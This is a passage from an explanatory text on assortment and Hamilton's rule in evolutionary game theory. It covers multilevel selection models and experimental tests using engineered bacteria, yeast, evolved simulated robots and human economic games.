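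Allen and Nowak concluded that inclusive fitness does not exist for games in general, and that it gives less information than a direct calculation when it does exist. Taylor (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule in finite populations with synergistic interactions*, replied by deriving their condition from inclusive fitness. If selection is weak and mutation is rare, a game with synergy d has the same outcome as a donation game with benefit b + d/2 and cost c − d/2. Hamilton's rule becomes

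r(b + d/2) > c − d/2.

For the textbook game (b = 4, c = 1, d = −1), the adjusted benefit is 3.5 and the adjusted cost is 1.5, so the threshold is again 3/7.

This answers the first objection for the family model. The second still partly holds, because different games can have the same adjusted benefit and cost. The teamwork game (T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0) has the same adjusted benefit (3.5) and cost (1.5) as the textbook game, but in a large population it has two stable states, while the textbook game has a stable mixture. The adjusted rule correctly predicts which strategy is more likely to take over, but it can't be used to tell these two kinds of game apart.

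### Any strength of selection

Weak selection simplifies the algebra, but many real fitness differences are large. Cooney, Allen and Veller allowed for selection of any strength by using the Moran process and setting fitness equal to e^(w × payoff), where w is the strength of selection. This keeps fitness positive even when a payoff is negative. The formula also suits organisms that have many interactions, each of which multiplies their fitness by a small factor. When w is close to zero, it nearly equals the more common 1 + w × payoff.

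Let A(x) be the cooperators' average payoff minus the defectors' under Grafen's rule, when a fraction x of the population cooperates. The number of cooperators goes up when a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and down when the reverse happens. Both events require one member of each type, so the numbers of each type cancel when we divide one probability by the other:

(chance of one more cooperator)/(chance of one fewer) = e^(wA(x)).

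A takeover by cooperators and a takeover by defectors pass through the same mixed populations in opposite directions. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is therefore the product of these factors for every number of cooperators from 1 to N − 1. Multiplying the factors means adding up the values of A. Since A(x) changes along a straight line as x rises, its average over all the mixed populations is its value at x = 1/2, which is

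A(1/2) = ½[R + S − T − P + r(R + T − P − S)].

There are N − 1 mixed populations, so

ρC/ρD = e^(w(N − 1)A(1/2)).

The ratio is above 1 when A(1/2) is positive, which gives Allen and Nowak's condition again. Stronger selection or a larger population moves the ratio further from 1 without changing which strategy has the advantage. (The formula is exact because the model lets a player's random partner be the player itself.)

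The next table applies it to the textbook game with N = 100 and w = 0.1. The last column assumes that mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions.

| r | ρC/ρD | Share of time in full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.012 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 3/7 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 380 | 99.7% |

At r = 0.5, cooperation would always take over in an infinite population. But in a population of 100, one cooperator among 99 defectors takes over only about 3.8% of the time, and one defector among 99 cooperators about 0.3% of the time. Without selection, both figures would be 1%.

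The ratio compares the two strategies, so it does not show how easily either can spread. The teamwork game has the same ratio as the textbook game at every r. But at r = 3/7, a single mutant of either type takes over about 1.6% of the time in the textbook game and only 0.6% of the time in the teamwork game, because rare players do well in the textbook game and badly in the teamwork game. A population playing the teamwork game would switch between cooperation and defection less often than one playing the textbook game, although it would still spend half its time in each.

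### Two senses in which assortment helps

Biologists often test a broader claim, that species or groups with closer relatives cooperate more. To examine it, Cooney and colleagues asked what happens to cooperation as r increases. They defined two ways in which more assortment can favour it:

- in the strong sense, raising r makes a gain of one cooperator more likely relative to a loss of one, whatever the current number of cooperators;
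- in the weak sense, raising r increases ρC/ρD.

Assortment can help cooperation in either sense even if defection remains more likely to take over. In the textbook game, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the ratio about thirtyfold but leaves it below 1.

The strong sense applies if R ≥ S and T ≥ P, with at least one inequality strict. Both types of player then do at least as well with a cooperating partner as with a defecting one. Every Prisoner's Dilemma, hawk-dove game and stag hunt meets this condition. The weak sense requires only R + T > P + S.

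A game with R = 10, S = 1, T = 8 and P = 9 separates the two. A cooperator gains 9 from having a cooperating partner instead of a defecting one, but a defector loses 1. As r rises, the cooperators' advantage changes at the rate

9(1 − x) − x = 9 − 10x,

which is negative when more than 90% of the population cooperates. At that point, assortment mainly spares the few defectors their less profitable meetings with cooperators. Any population of more than 10 can reach such a mixture, so assortment doesn't help in the strong sense. It still increases ρC/ρD, because it helps cooperators more than defectors on average over all the mixtures.

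Assortment can fail in both senses. If R = 5, P = 4, S = 3 and T = 1, a cooperator gains 2 from meeting its own type instead of the other, but a defector gains 3, so more assortment lowers ρC/ρD. Allen and Nowak had likewise found that assortment among siblings promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not necessarily in other games.

Cooney and colleagues extended the result to one game for larger groups. Each cooperator in a group of n pays c to give every member b, including itself. The cooperators' advantage is

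b − c + (n − 1)rb,

so a larger r helps them however common they are. In groups of five with b = 1 and c = 2, they do better than defectors once r exceeds 1/4.

### Nests

Cooney and colleagues also showed how animals could come to interact as the model requires. In their example, each of N nests has one adult, which produces many young that share its strategy. Each young animal has a fraction r of its interactions with nest-mates and the rest with random young from the whole population. One young animal then becomes the new head of each nest. With a small probability μ it comes from the population at large, and otherwise it comes from the same nest. In both cases, fitter young are more likely to become the head.

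If μ is extremely small, two nests almost never receive outsiders in the same generation, so at most one nest changes its strategy at a time, as in the Moran process.

Nest-mates compete for their own nest nearly all the time. In Peter Taylor's 1992 model of limited dispersal, local competition cancelled the benefit of helping relatives. It doesn't cancel that benefit here, because nest-mates have the same strategy and it makes no difference which of them wins. Strategies compete only when an outsider can take over a nest, and the candidates then come from the whole population.

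### When groups compete

In 2019, the mathematician Daniel Cooney added Grafen's rule to a model in which a very large number of very large groups compete. Players interact only within their own group, where they meet their own type with probability r and a random group member otherwise. Cooperators and defectors in each group follow the replicator equation. At the same time, groups with higher average payoffs copy themselves more often, and each copy replaces a random group.

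If f is the density of groups in which a fraction x cooperates, it changes according to

∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x[x(1 − x)A(x)f] + λf[G(x) − Ḡ].

The first term describes selection within groups, where A(x) is again the cooperators' payoff advantage. The second describes competition between groups. G(x) is a group's average payoff, Ḡ is the average over all groups, and λ is the strength of selection between groups relative to selection within them.

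The outcome also depends on how many groups start close to full cooperation. Cooney measures this with an exponent θ. For small y, the share of groups in which less than a fraction y of members defect is proportional to y^θ. Groups with under 1% defectors are ten times as common as groups with under 0.1% if θ is 1, and a hundred times as common if θ is 2, so groups very close to full cooperation are rarer when θ is larger.

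A rough calculation shows how much group competition cooperation needs. In a group with very few defectors, defectors get more than cooperators by

s = (T − R) − r(T − P).

Their share of the group grows by a factor of e^(st) in time t. A group that still has few defectors at the end must therefore have started with far fewer, and the supply of such groups shrinks by a factor of e^(θst). Meanwhile, groups near full cooperation average R and groups of defectors average P, so the cooperative groups outgrow the others by a factor of e^(λ(R − P)t). Cooperation survives if this growth is faster than the losses:

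λ > θ[(T − R) − r(T − P)]/(R − P).

Cooney obtains the same threshold from the full equation. It falls linearly as r rises, because assortment reduces the defectors' advantage in cooperative groups while leaving R and P unchanged.

When cooperation survives, the groups settle into a lasting mix of cooperation levels. Their growth and losses must then balance, so λ(R − Ḡ) = θs and the average payoff Ḡ is R − θs/λ. The next table gives results for the textbook game with θ = 1 at four values of r. Defection would take over any single group at all four values.

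| r | Defectors' advantage s | λ must exceed | Average payoff, λ = 0.8 | Average payoff, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Cooperation survives with group competition at λ = 0.8 and assortment at r = 0.2, although neither would be enough alone. Without assortment, λ would have to be above 1, and without group competition, r would have to be above 1/3.

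The pattern changes once r is high enough for cooperators to invade a group of defectors. In the textbook game, each group would then reach a stable mixture by itself if r is between 1/3 and 1/2. For group competition to lift cooperation above that mixture, λ must exceed

θ(T + S − R − P)/(R − S),

or 1/3 when θ is 1. This value follows from putting the Grafen matrix into Cooney's formula for hawk-dove games, and it does not depend on r. More assortment reduces the defectors' advantage, but it also raises the payoff of the mixture that fully cooperative groups have to beat, and the two effects cancel.

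In the teamwork game, when r is between the same two values, a single group can end in either full cooperation or full defection, depending on its starting mixture. With any amount of competition between groups, all groups end up fully cooperative, provided that some start close enough to full cooperation.

### When a group does best with some defectors

A group's average payoff isn't always highest when everyone cooperates. If T + S is greater than 2R, a mixed pair earns more in total than two cooperators do, so a randomly paired group does best with some defectors. The textbook payoffs do not meet this condition, but T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 do, because a mixed pair earns 8 and two cooperators earn 6. With random pairing, the average payoff in a group is

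G(x) = 1 + 6x − 4x².

It peaks at 3.25 when 75% of the group cooperates, compared with 3 when everyone does.

Assortment makes mixed pairs less common, so it removes the source of this extra payoff. With assortment r, the average becomes

G(x) = 1 + (6 − 4r)x − 4(1 − r)x².

As r rises, the best share of cooperators increases and the payoff at that share decreases. Full cooperation is best once r reaches

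(S + T − 2R)/(S + T − R − P),

which is 2/4, or 1/2, for these payoffs. Putting r = 1/2 into the formula for G(x) gives 1 + 4x − 2x², whose slope is zero at x = 1, so the best group is just reaching full cooperation.

In Cooney's model, competition between groups does not bring them to their best composition, however strong it is. The overall average is R − θs/λ, so it can approach R as λ rises but never exceed it. Cooney calls this limit a "shadow of lower-level selection". The next table compares the best groups with the most common groups when competition between groups is extremely strong.

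| r | Best share of cooperators | Payoff at the best share | Most common share | Payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 3.25 | 50% | 3 |
| 0.25 | 83% | 3.08 | 67% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 3 | 100% | 3 |

Groups with 75% cooperators grow fastest under random pairing, but the share of defectors inside them keeps rising. Only groups that started with fewer defectors can replace these groups. The groups that last longest started extremely close to full cooperation and spend most of their history there, growing at a rate set by R.

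At r = 0.5 the most common groups are also the best ones, but only because the best payoff has fallen to 3, so groups still cannot earn 3.25. Cooney therefore concludes that assortment does not erase the shadow, even though it lowers the amount of group competition needed for cooperation and raises the average payoff when λ is finite.

Cooney also modelled players whose success depends on a weighted average of their own payoff and their partner's, which produces the matrix that Taylor and Nowak used for kin selection. If both payoffs have equal weight, selection within each group leads to 75% cooperators and an average payoff of 3.25. Full assortment leads to universal cooperation but a lower average payoff of 3.

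### Reciprocity and networks inside groups

Reciprocity behaves more like assortment when groups compete than it does in a single population. If cooperators recognise defectors with probability q and refuse to help them, defectors in a cooperative group have an advantage of (T − R) − q(T − P). The threshold for λ is therefore the same as under assortment, with q in place of r. Rare reciprocators cannot invade, but this does not affect the threshold, because some groups in Cooney's model start close to full cooperation.

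Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, put these results into simple rules for the donation game. With assortment, cooperation survives if

b/c > 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + θr).

With λ = θ and r = 1/4, b/c must exceed 1.6. It would have to exceed 2 with group competition alone and 4 with assortment alone.

They also placed the players in each group on a network. Without group competition, a network with k neighbours per player and death–birth updating has the same threshold for the donation game as assortment with r = 1/k. With group competition, the two thresholds differ. If λ is 4θ, the thresholds are as follows.

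| How players meet within groups | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| Random pairing | 1.25 |
| Assortment, r = 1/3 | 1.15 |
| Network with three neighbours | 1.32 |

The network makes cooperation harder than random pairing does when b/c is below 5/3, because defectors in a mostly cooperative group then have a larger advantage. This matters when groups compete, since strong group competition can sustain cooperation even when b is only slightly larger than c. In a single group the disadvantage is easy to miss, because cooperation on the network fails anyway unless b/c exceeds 3. Assortment, by contrast, reduces the defectors' advantage at any b/c.

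Real populations have a limited number of groups, and chance affects both levels of competition. Cooney, Levin and colleagues also considered m groups of n players in which selection within groups is much faster than selection between them. Let W be the strength of selection between groups divided by its strength within groups. With payoffs from Grafen's rule, their condition for cooperation to have the higher fixation probability becomes

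W > [(n − 1)/(2(m − 2))] × [(T + P − R − S) − r(R + T − P − S)]/(R − P).

The right-hand side reaches zero at the r where the two strategies are equally likely to take over a single finite population. For the textbook game with 11 groups of 10, W must exceed 0.75 at r = 0 and 0.4 at r = 0.2. Once r reaches 3/7, cooperation no longer requires group competition.

### How general is the limit on group payoffs?

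The shadow of lower-level selection also appears outside games between pairs. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) proves that groups settle into a lasting spread in a much broader class of models, and finds a similar limit on their average payoff. In these models, defectors must do better than cooperators within every mixed group, and fully cooperative groups must do better than groups of defectors, but payoffs can otherwise depend on the mixture in almost any smooth way.

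In these models, each group's growth rate depends only on its own members. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) examines groups that compete in pairs, which is closer to a fight over territory because a group's success also depends on its opponent, and investigates whether the same limit applies.

In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma within groups, and groups play another against each other, with each group's average level of cooperation as its strategy. If individuals meet at random within groups and groups also meet at random, selection opposes cooperation at both levels, so cooperation cannot evolve. The paper therefore studies groups that play against their neighbours.

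## From 2009: tests with microbes, robots and people

To match Grafen's model closely, a laboratory experiment must satisfy three conditions. Players must meet their own type more often than chance, with the same r whatever the mix of types. Successful strategies must leave more copies, and players must compete with the whole population, not mainly with their partners. Experiments with bacteria and simulated robots nearly meet all three conditions. People are harder to fit to the model because they can often change whom they meet by changing their behaviour.

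### Bacteria that share a resistance signal

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler engineered two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* for *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (2009). Producers make a small molecule that leaks out of the cell and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance in any cell it enters. Nonproducers carry the same resistance gene but don't make the molecule. Making it slows growth, so nonproducers multiply faster when the two strains share a culture containing the antibiotic. But the more producers a culture starts with, the more it grows as a whole.

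The paper gives a made-up example of how these two effects combine. Three cultures of equal size start with 75%, 50% and 25% producers, and the producers' share drops by five percentage points in each. The first culture grows by a factor of 4.5, the second by 3 and the third by 1.5. Producers then make up 53.3% of all the cells, up from 50%, although their share fell in every culture. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

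To produce it with real bacteria, Chuang and colleagues mixed the strains by hand in 12 proportions, from no producers to all producers. They grew the cultures in antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours and then pooled the ten that contained both strains. Across 19 trials, the producers' share of the pool rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

The assortment can be calculated from the starting proportions of producers in the ten mixed cultures, which were about 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, plus one at 95%. The average producer was therefore in a culture with 69% producers, and the average nonproducer in one with 37%. The difference, about 0.32, is the index of assortativity. The experimenters created this assortment by pipetting, and nothing would have re-created it in the next generation.

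In a second experiment, the team left the assortment to chance. They diluted a mixture so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only a few founding cells, or none. The founders multiplied without antibiotic, their descendants grew in antibiotic for 12 hours, and the team then pooled all the wells. The producers' overall share rose if the average number of founders per well was small enough. When the team repeated the cycle, using each pool to found the next set of wells, producers rose from 10% to more than 95% of the population within several rounds.

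This procedure closely resembles Grafen's pairing rule. Suppose a well has M founders that multiply equally before the antibiotic arrives. Two cells from that well then descend from the same founder with probability 1/M, and from two separate random founders otherwise. So r is 1/M, whether producers are rare or common. It is 1/4 with four founders and 1 with a single founder. *Understanding microbial cooperation* (Damore and Gore, 2012) also gives r as 1/M for groups that start from M random cells.

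The timing of the pooling also mattered. Chuang and colleagues point out that cultures left until they stop growing reach similar sizes, even if one began with 20% producers and another with 80%. The more cooperative cultures then have no extra cells to contribute to the pool, so Simpson's paradox cannot occur. Similarly, in Taylor's model of limited dispersal, relatives lose the benefit of helping one another because they compete for a fixed number of local places.

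### When benefits level off

The 2009 experiments showed that assortment can reverse the direction of selection, but they did not show whether Hamilton's rule predicts when it will. The same team examined this in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010). They varied both the growth difference between the strains and the effect of the shared molecule on growth. Growth did not rise in proportion to the amount of the molecule, which limited how well the rule could predict. This is the *E. coli* experiment that Allen, Nowak and Wilson cited against the regression version of the rule.

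Damore and Gore argue that such failures occur because the measured b and c depend on the mixture of types, as they do in games with synergy. Changing r changes the mixtures that cells experience, so a threshold measured in one population may not hold in another.

Yeast cells use an enzyme to break down table sugar outside the cell. A cell that makes the enzyme keeps only about 1% of the resulting glucose, and the rest drifts away to its neighbours. If growth were proportional to glucose, producers would always win when making the enzyme reduced growth by less than 1% of the maximum rate, and always lose when it reduced growth by more. Experiments found instead that growth rises roughly as glucose to the power 0.15.

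With that curve, a lone producer can grow at half the maximum rate, before subtracting the cost, on its 1% share. Increasing producers from 0 to 10% of the population raises a nonproducer's growth from nothing to 71% of the maximum, while increasing them from 90% to 100% raises it only from 98% to just under 100%. In the model, producers and nonproducers therefore coexist at any cost between about 0.2% and 50% of maximum growth. Real yeast cultures also settle into a mixture. The game is a snowdrift game, in which rare cooperators invade even at r = 0, so the survival of producers is not evidence of assortment.

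Damore and Gore also note that because growth is exponential, effects on the growth rate would not add up in the final number of cells even if they added up in the rate. The simple form of Hamilton's rule is then accurate only when selection is weak, but microbes often face strong selection, as when a cell starves because it cannot digest the only available sugar.

Some microbes also create their own assortment. Yeast cells with an active *FLO1* gene stick together in clumps, which protect the cells inside from harmful substances such as alcohol. Biologists call *FLO1* a green-beard gene, after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one. Such a gene may fail when it is rare, because its carriers seldom find one another, as in Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza's model of selective assortment. Rare types don't have this problem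 in the dilution experiment, because a founder's descendants stay together in the same well.

Comparisons between species test the looser prediction that more relatedness goes with more cooperation. In *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, Simonet and McNally (2021) found that relatedness predicts how many cooperative genes a species carries across the diverse bacteria of the human gut. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but such comparisons cannot locate a threshold.

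### Robots with known costs and benefits

Simulations let the experimenter fix b, c and r separately. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), Waibel, Floreano and Keller simulated populations of 1,600 small robots in 200 groups of eight. Each robot pushed food items towards a white wall. For every item it delivered, it either kept a reward of c or gave it up so that the other seven robots in its group could split a benefit of b equally. A small neural network controlled each robot's wheels and its choice to share, and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections.

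The researchers used five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1 and five ratios of cost to benefit from 0.01 to 1. They ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times, with 500 generations per run. Robots passed on their genes in proportion to their payoffs, in competition with the whole population.

Sharing became common in all the combinations with r above c/b and rare in all those with r below it. Where r equalled c/b, robots shared about half of their items, as they had at the start. Separate populations also differed much more in these cases, with a standardised variance between them of 0.204, compared with less than 0.02 on either side of the threshold. Selection favours neither behaviour when rb equals c, so chance determines how each population evolves.

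The researchers set relatedness by cloning. For an r of 0.75, each group had seven copies of one robot and one copy of another. Each of the seven clones had six clones among its seven partners, and the odd robot had none, so the average was 0.75. Grafen's rule instead gives every player the same r. This difference doesn't affect the direction of selection here. Each shared item has the same value however many others are shared, so only the average matters. With synergy, groups composed differently could give different results at the same r, as in van Veelen's three-player stag hunt.

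The costs and benefits were fixed before the robots evolved, so the experiment could have contradicted Hamilton's rule. The risk came from the robots' genetics, because the rule's usual derivations assume small and independent genetic effects. Waibel and colleagues tested single mutations in two of the evolved treatments and found that more than 40% changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect also depended on which version of another gene the robot carried. The rule still predicted the switch to sharing.

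The experiment cannot distinguish Grafen's matrix from the inclusive-fitness matrix, because the two give the same predictions whenever payoffs are additive. Adding a bonus for two robots that share with each other could distinguish the matrices. The prediction would then depend on whether mutations changed the amount of sharing slightly or switched sharing on completely.

*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an earlier experiment by the same team that did involve joint action. Robots could push small tokens alone or work together to push large ones that were too heavy for one robot. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots evolved to push the large ones even though this reduced their own fitness. The review presents this result as quantitative support for Hamilton's rule, but the precise thresholds come from the sharing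 task.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports the robot experiment that most closely matches Grafen's rule. Each of 100 robots was paired with either a random partner (r = 0) or a clone of itself (r = 1). In 10 runs of 500 generations under each condition, helping stayed very low among random partners and rose to high levels among clones. Robots with random partners evolved to avoid helping, so they helped even less often than they would have by accident. These two values of r are the ends of Grafen's scale, where nearly every theory of assortment makes the same prediction.

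### People who can change their partners

Unlike a bacterium in a well, a person in an experiment might be able to choose to cooperate to get better partners. If the experimenter uses Grafen's rule to pair people by their current moves, and r is high enough, cooperating earns more than defecting, so a selfish person who understands the rule will cooperate.

If the experimenter pairs people by something fixed in advance, such as group membership, changing your move no longer changes your partner, so defecting always earns more. Cooperation can then spread only if people copy those who do well or care about something besides their own earnings.

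Grimm and Mengel (2009), in *Cooperation in viscous populations*, studied a case between these two. People played a Prisoner's Dilemma and could repeatedly choose between two groups, one of which offered a smaller gain from defecting. Joining that group could signal a willingness to cooperate. People were more likely to meet members of their own group than by chance, which the paper calls viscosity. Cooperators and defectors sorted themselves into different groups, and cooperation stayed high. Higher viscosity increased it sharply.

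Viscosity differs from Grafen's r because a group can contain both cooperators and defectors. Suppose two groups of equal size have 80% and 20% cooperators, and people meet a member of their own group half of the time and a random person from either group otherwise. A cooperator then meets another cooperator 59% of the time and a defector meets one 41% of the time, so r, the difference between the two, is only 0.18. It would reach 0.5 if the groups were perfectly sorted. Assortment in such an experiment therefore depends partly on people's choices.

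Grimm and Mengel also found that higher viscosity increased people's preference for cooperation. Some of the rise in cooperation may have come from this change in motives, which has no counterpart in a model where strategies are inherited.

### Sorting by contribution

*Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping* (Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which contributing more directly improved people's chances of being grouped with other high contributors. Ninety-six students took part in eight sessions of 12 people, each lasting 80 rounds. In every round, each person divided 100 tokens between a private account and a group account. The computer then ranked the 12 people by what they had just contributed and put the top four in one group, the next four in another and the last four in a third, breaking ties at random.

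In half of the sessions, each token in a group account paid 0.5 tokens to each of the four members. Contributing everything therefore cost a person a net 50 tokens and gave the other three members a total of 150. If each person contributes either everything or nothing, the average earnings and the index of assortativity depend on the number of free riders as follows.

| Free riders among the 12 | Contributors earn | Free riders earn | Index |
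|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 183 | 150 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 180 | 200 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 186 | 250 | −0.09 |

Contributors do better than free riders when the index is above 50/150, or 1/3, which is Hamilton's threshold for these payoffs. The index varies widely with the number of free riders. If there are four, they fill the bottom group, but a single free rider is always grouped with three contributors.

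The theory predicts two free riders. Contributors then earn 180 and free riders 200, but neither would gain by switching. A contributor who stopped would drop to the bottom group and earn 150, and a free rider who started contributing would earn 186 on average. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would earn 50 instead of 100.

With two free riders, the average contribution should be 83.3 tokens, and the students averaged 83.8. In the other sessions, each token paid 0.3 tokens to every member. The prediction there was three free riders and an average of 75 tokens, and the students averaged 70.1. Average contributions came close to the predictions by the second round and stayed close.

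Individuals were much less predictable, and most switched between contributing everything and contributing nothing with no clear pattern. The averages alone don't show whether people were working out their best move or copying whatever had earned more, because copying would also keep the number of free riders in the first set of sessions at two or three. Because contributions were high almost from the start, the experiment also provides little evidence on whether a few contributors could have spread among free riders, the situation in which a constant r makes the most difference.

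### Measuring Kantian motives

Alger and Weibull's theory predicts that people whose preferences evolved under assortment should give some weight κ to what they would earn if their partner acted as they do, even when they now meet strangers at random. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) set out to measure that weight in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*.

A study in the Netherlands had 136 people play 18 two-person games: six Prisoner's Dilemmas in which one player moved first, six trust games and six bargaining games. Players were paired anonymously and at random, and each had an even chance of either role. Everyone said what they would do in both roles and what they expected others to do.

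One of the trust games shows how these answers can reveal a Kantian motive. The first player can refuse to invest, which leaves both with 30 points. If the first player invests, the second can either keep most of the proceeds, which gives the first player 10 points and the second 90, or share them, so that both get R. Someone who is sure that the partner will keep the money has no ordinary reason to care about R, because the partner won't share. But a person with a Kantian motive who would share in the second role also considers what would happen if the partner did the same. If they don't mind earning less than the partner, they invest when κ is at least 1/3 for R = 50, or at least 1/5 for R = 70.

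Among the 112 people with usable estimates, κ had a median of 0.10 and a mean of 0.13, and ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. When van Leeuwen and Alger divided the sample into two or three types, every type had a κ of roughly 0.1 and a dislike of earning less than the partner, earning more, or both. Adding the Kantian motive improved the fit of their models, and allowing for reciprocity hardly changed the motive's estimated size.

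The figure depends on other assumptions. If well-being rises with the logarithm of earnings, so that an extra point is worth less to people who already have more, κ is about 0.2. If people are assumed to know how others behave, instead of acting on the beliefs they reported, some types appear more moral and also spiteful.

In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, a person with no other motive always defects unless κ exceeds 1/4, so a κ of 0.1 would not be enough for cooperation. Yet in the experiment's Prisoner's Dilemmas, 31% of second players cooperated after their partner had cooperated, when defecting would have earned them more, compared with only 6% after their partner had defected. Dislike of unequal earnings can explain some of this.

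Because the experiment paired people at random, it measured a motive they brought with them, not the effect of assortment on their choices. A Kantian weight of 0.1 could have evolved under an r of 0.1, but it could also have come from upbringing or moral teaching. To test Alger and Weibull's prediction, researchers would also need an independent estimate of r in the populations where these preferences evolved.
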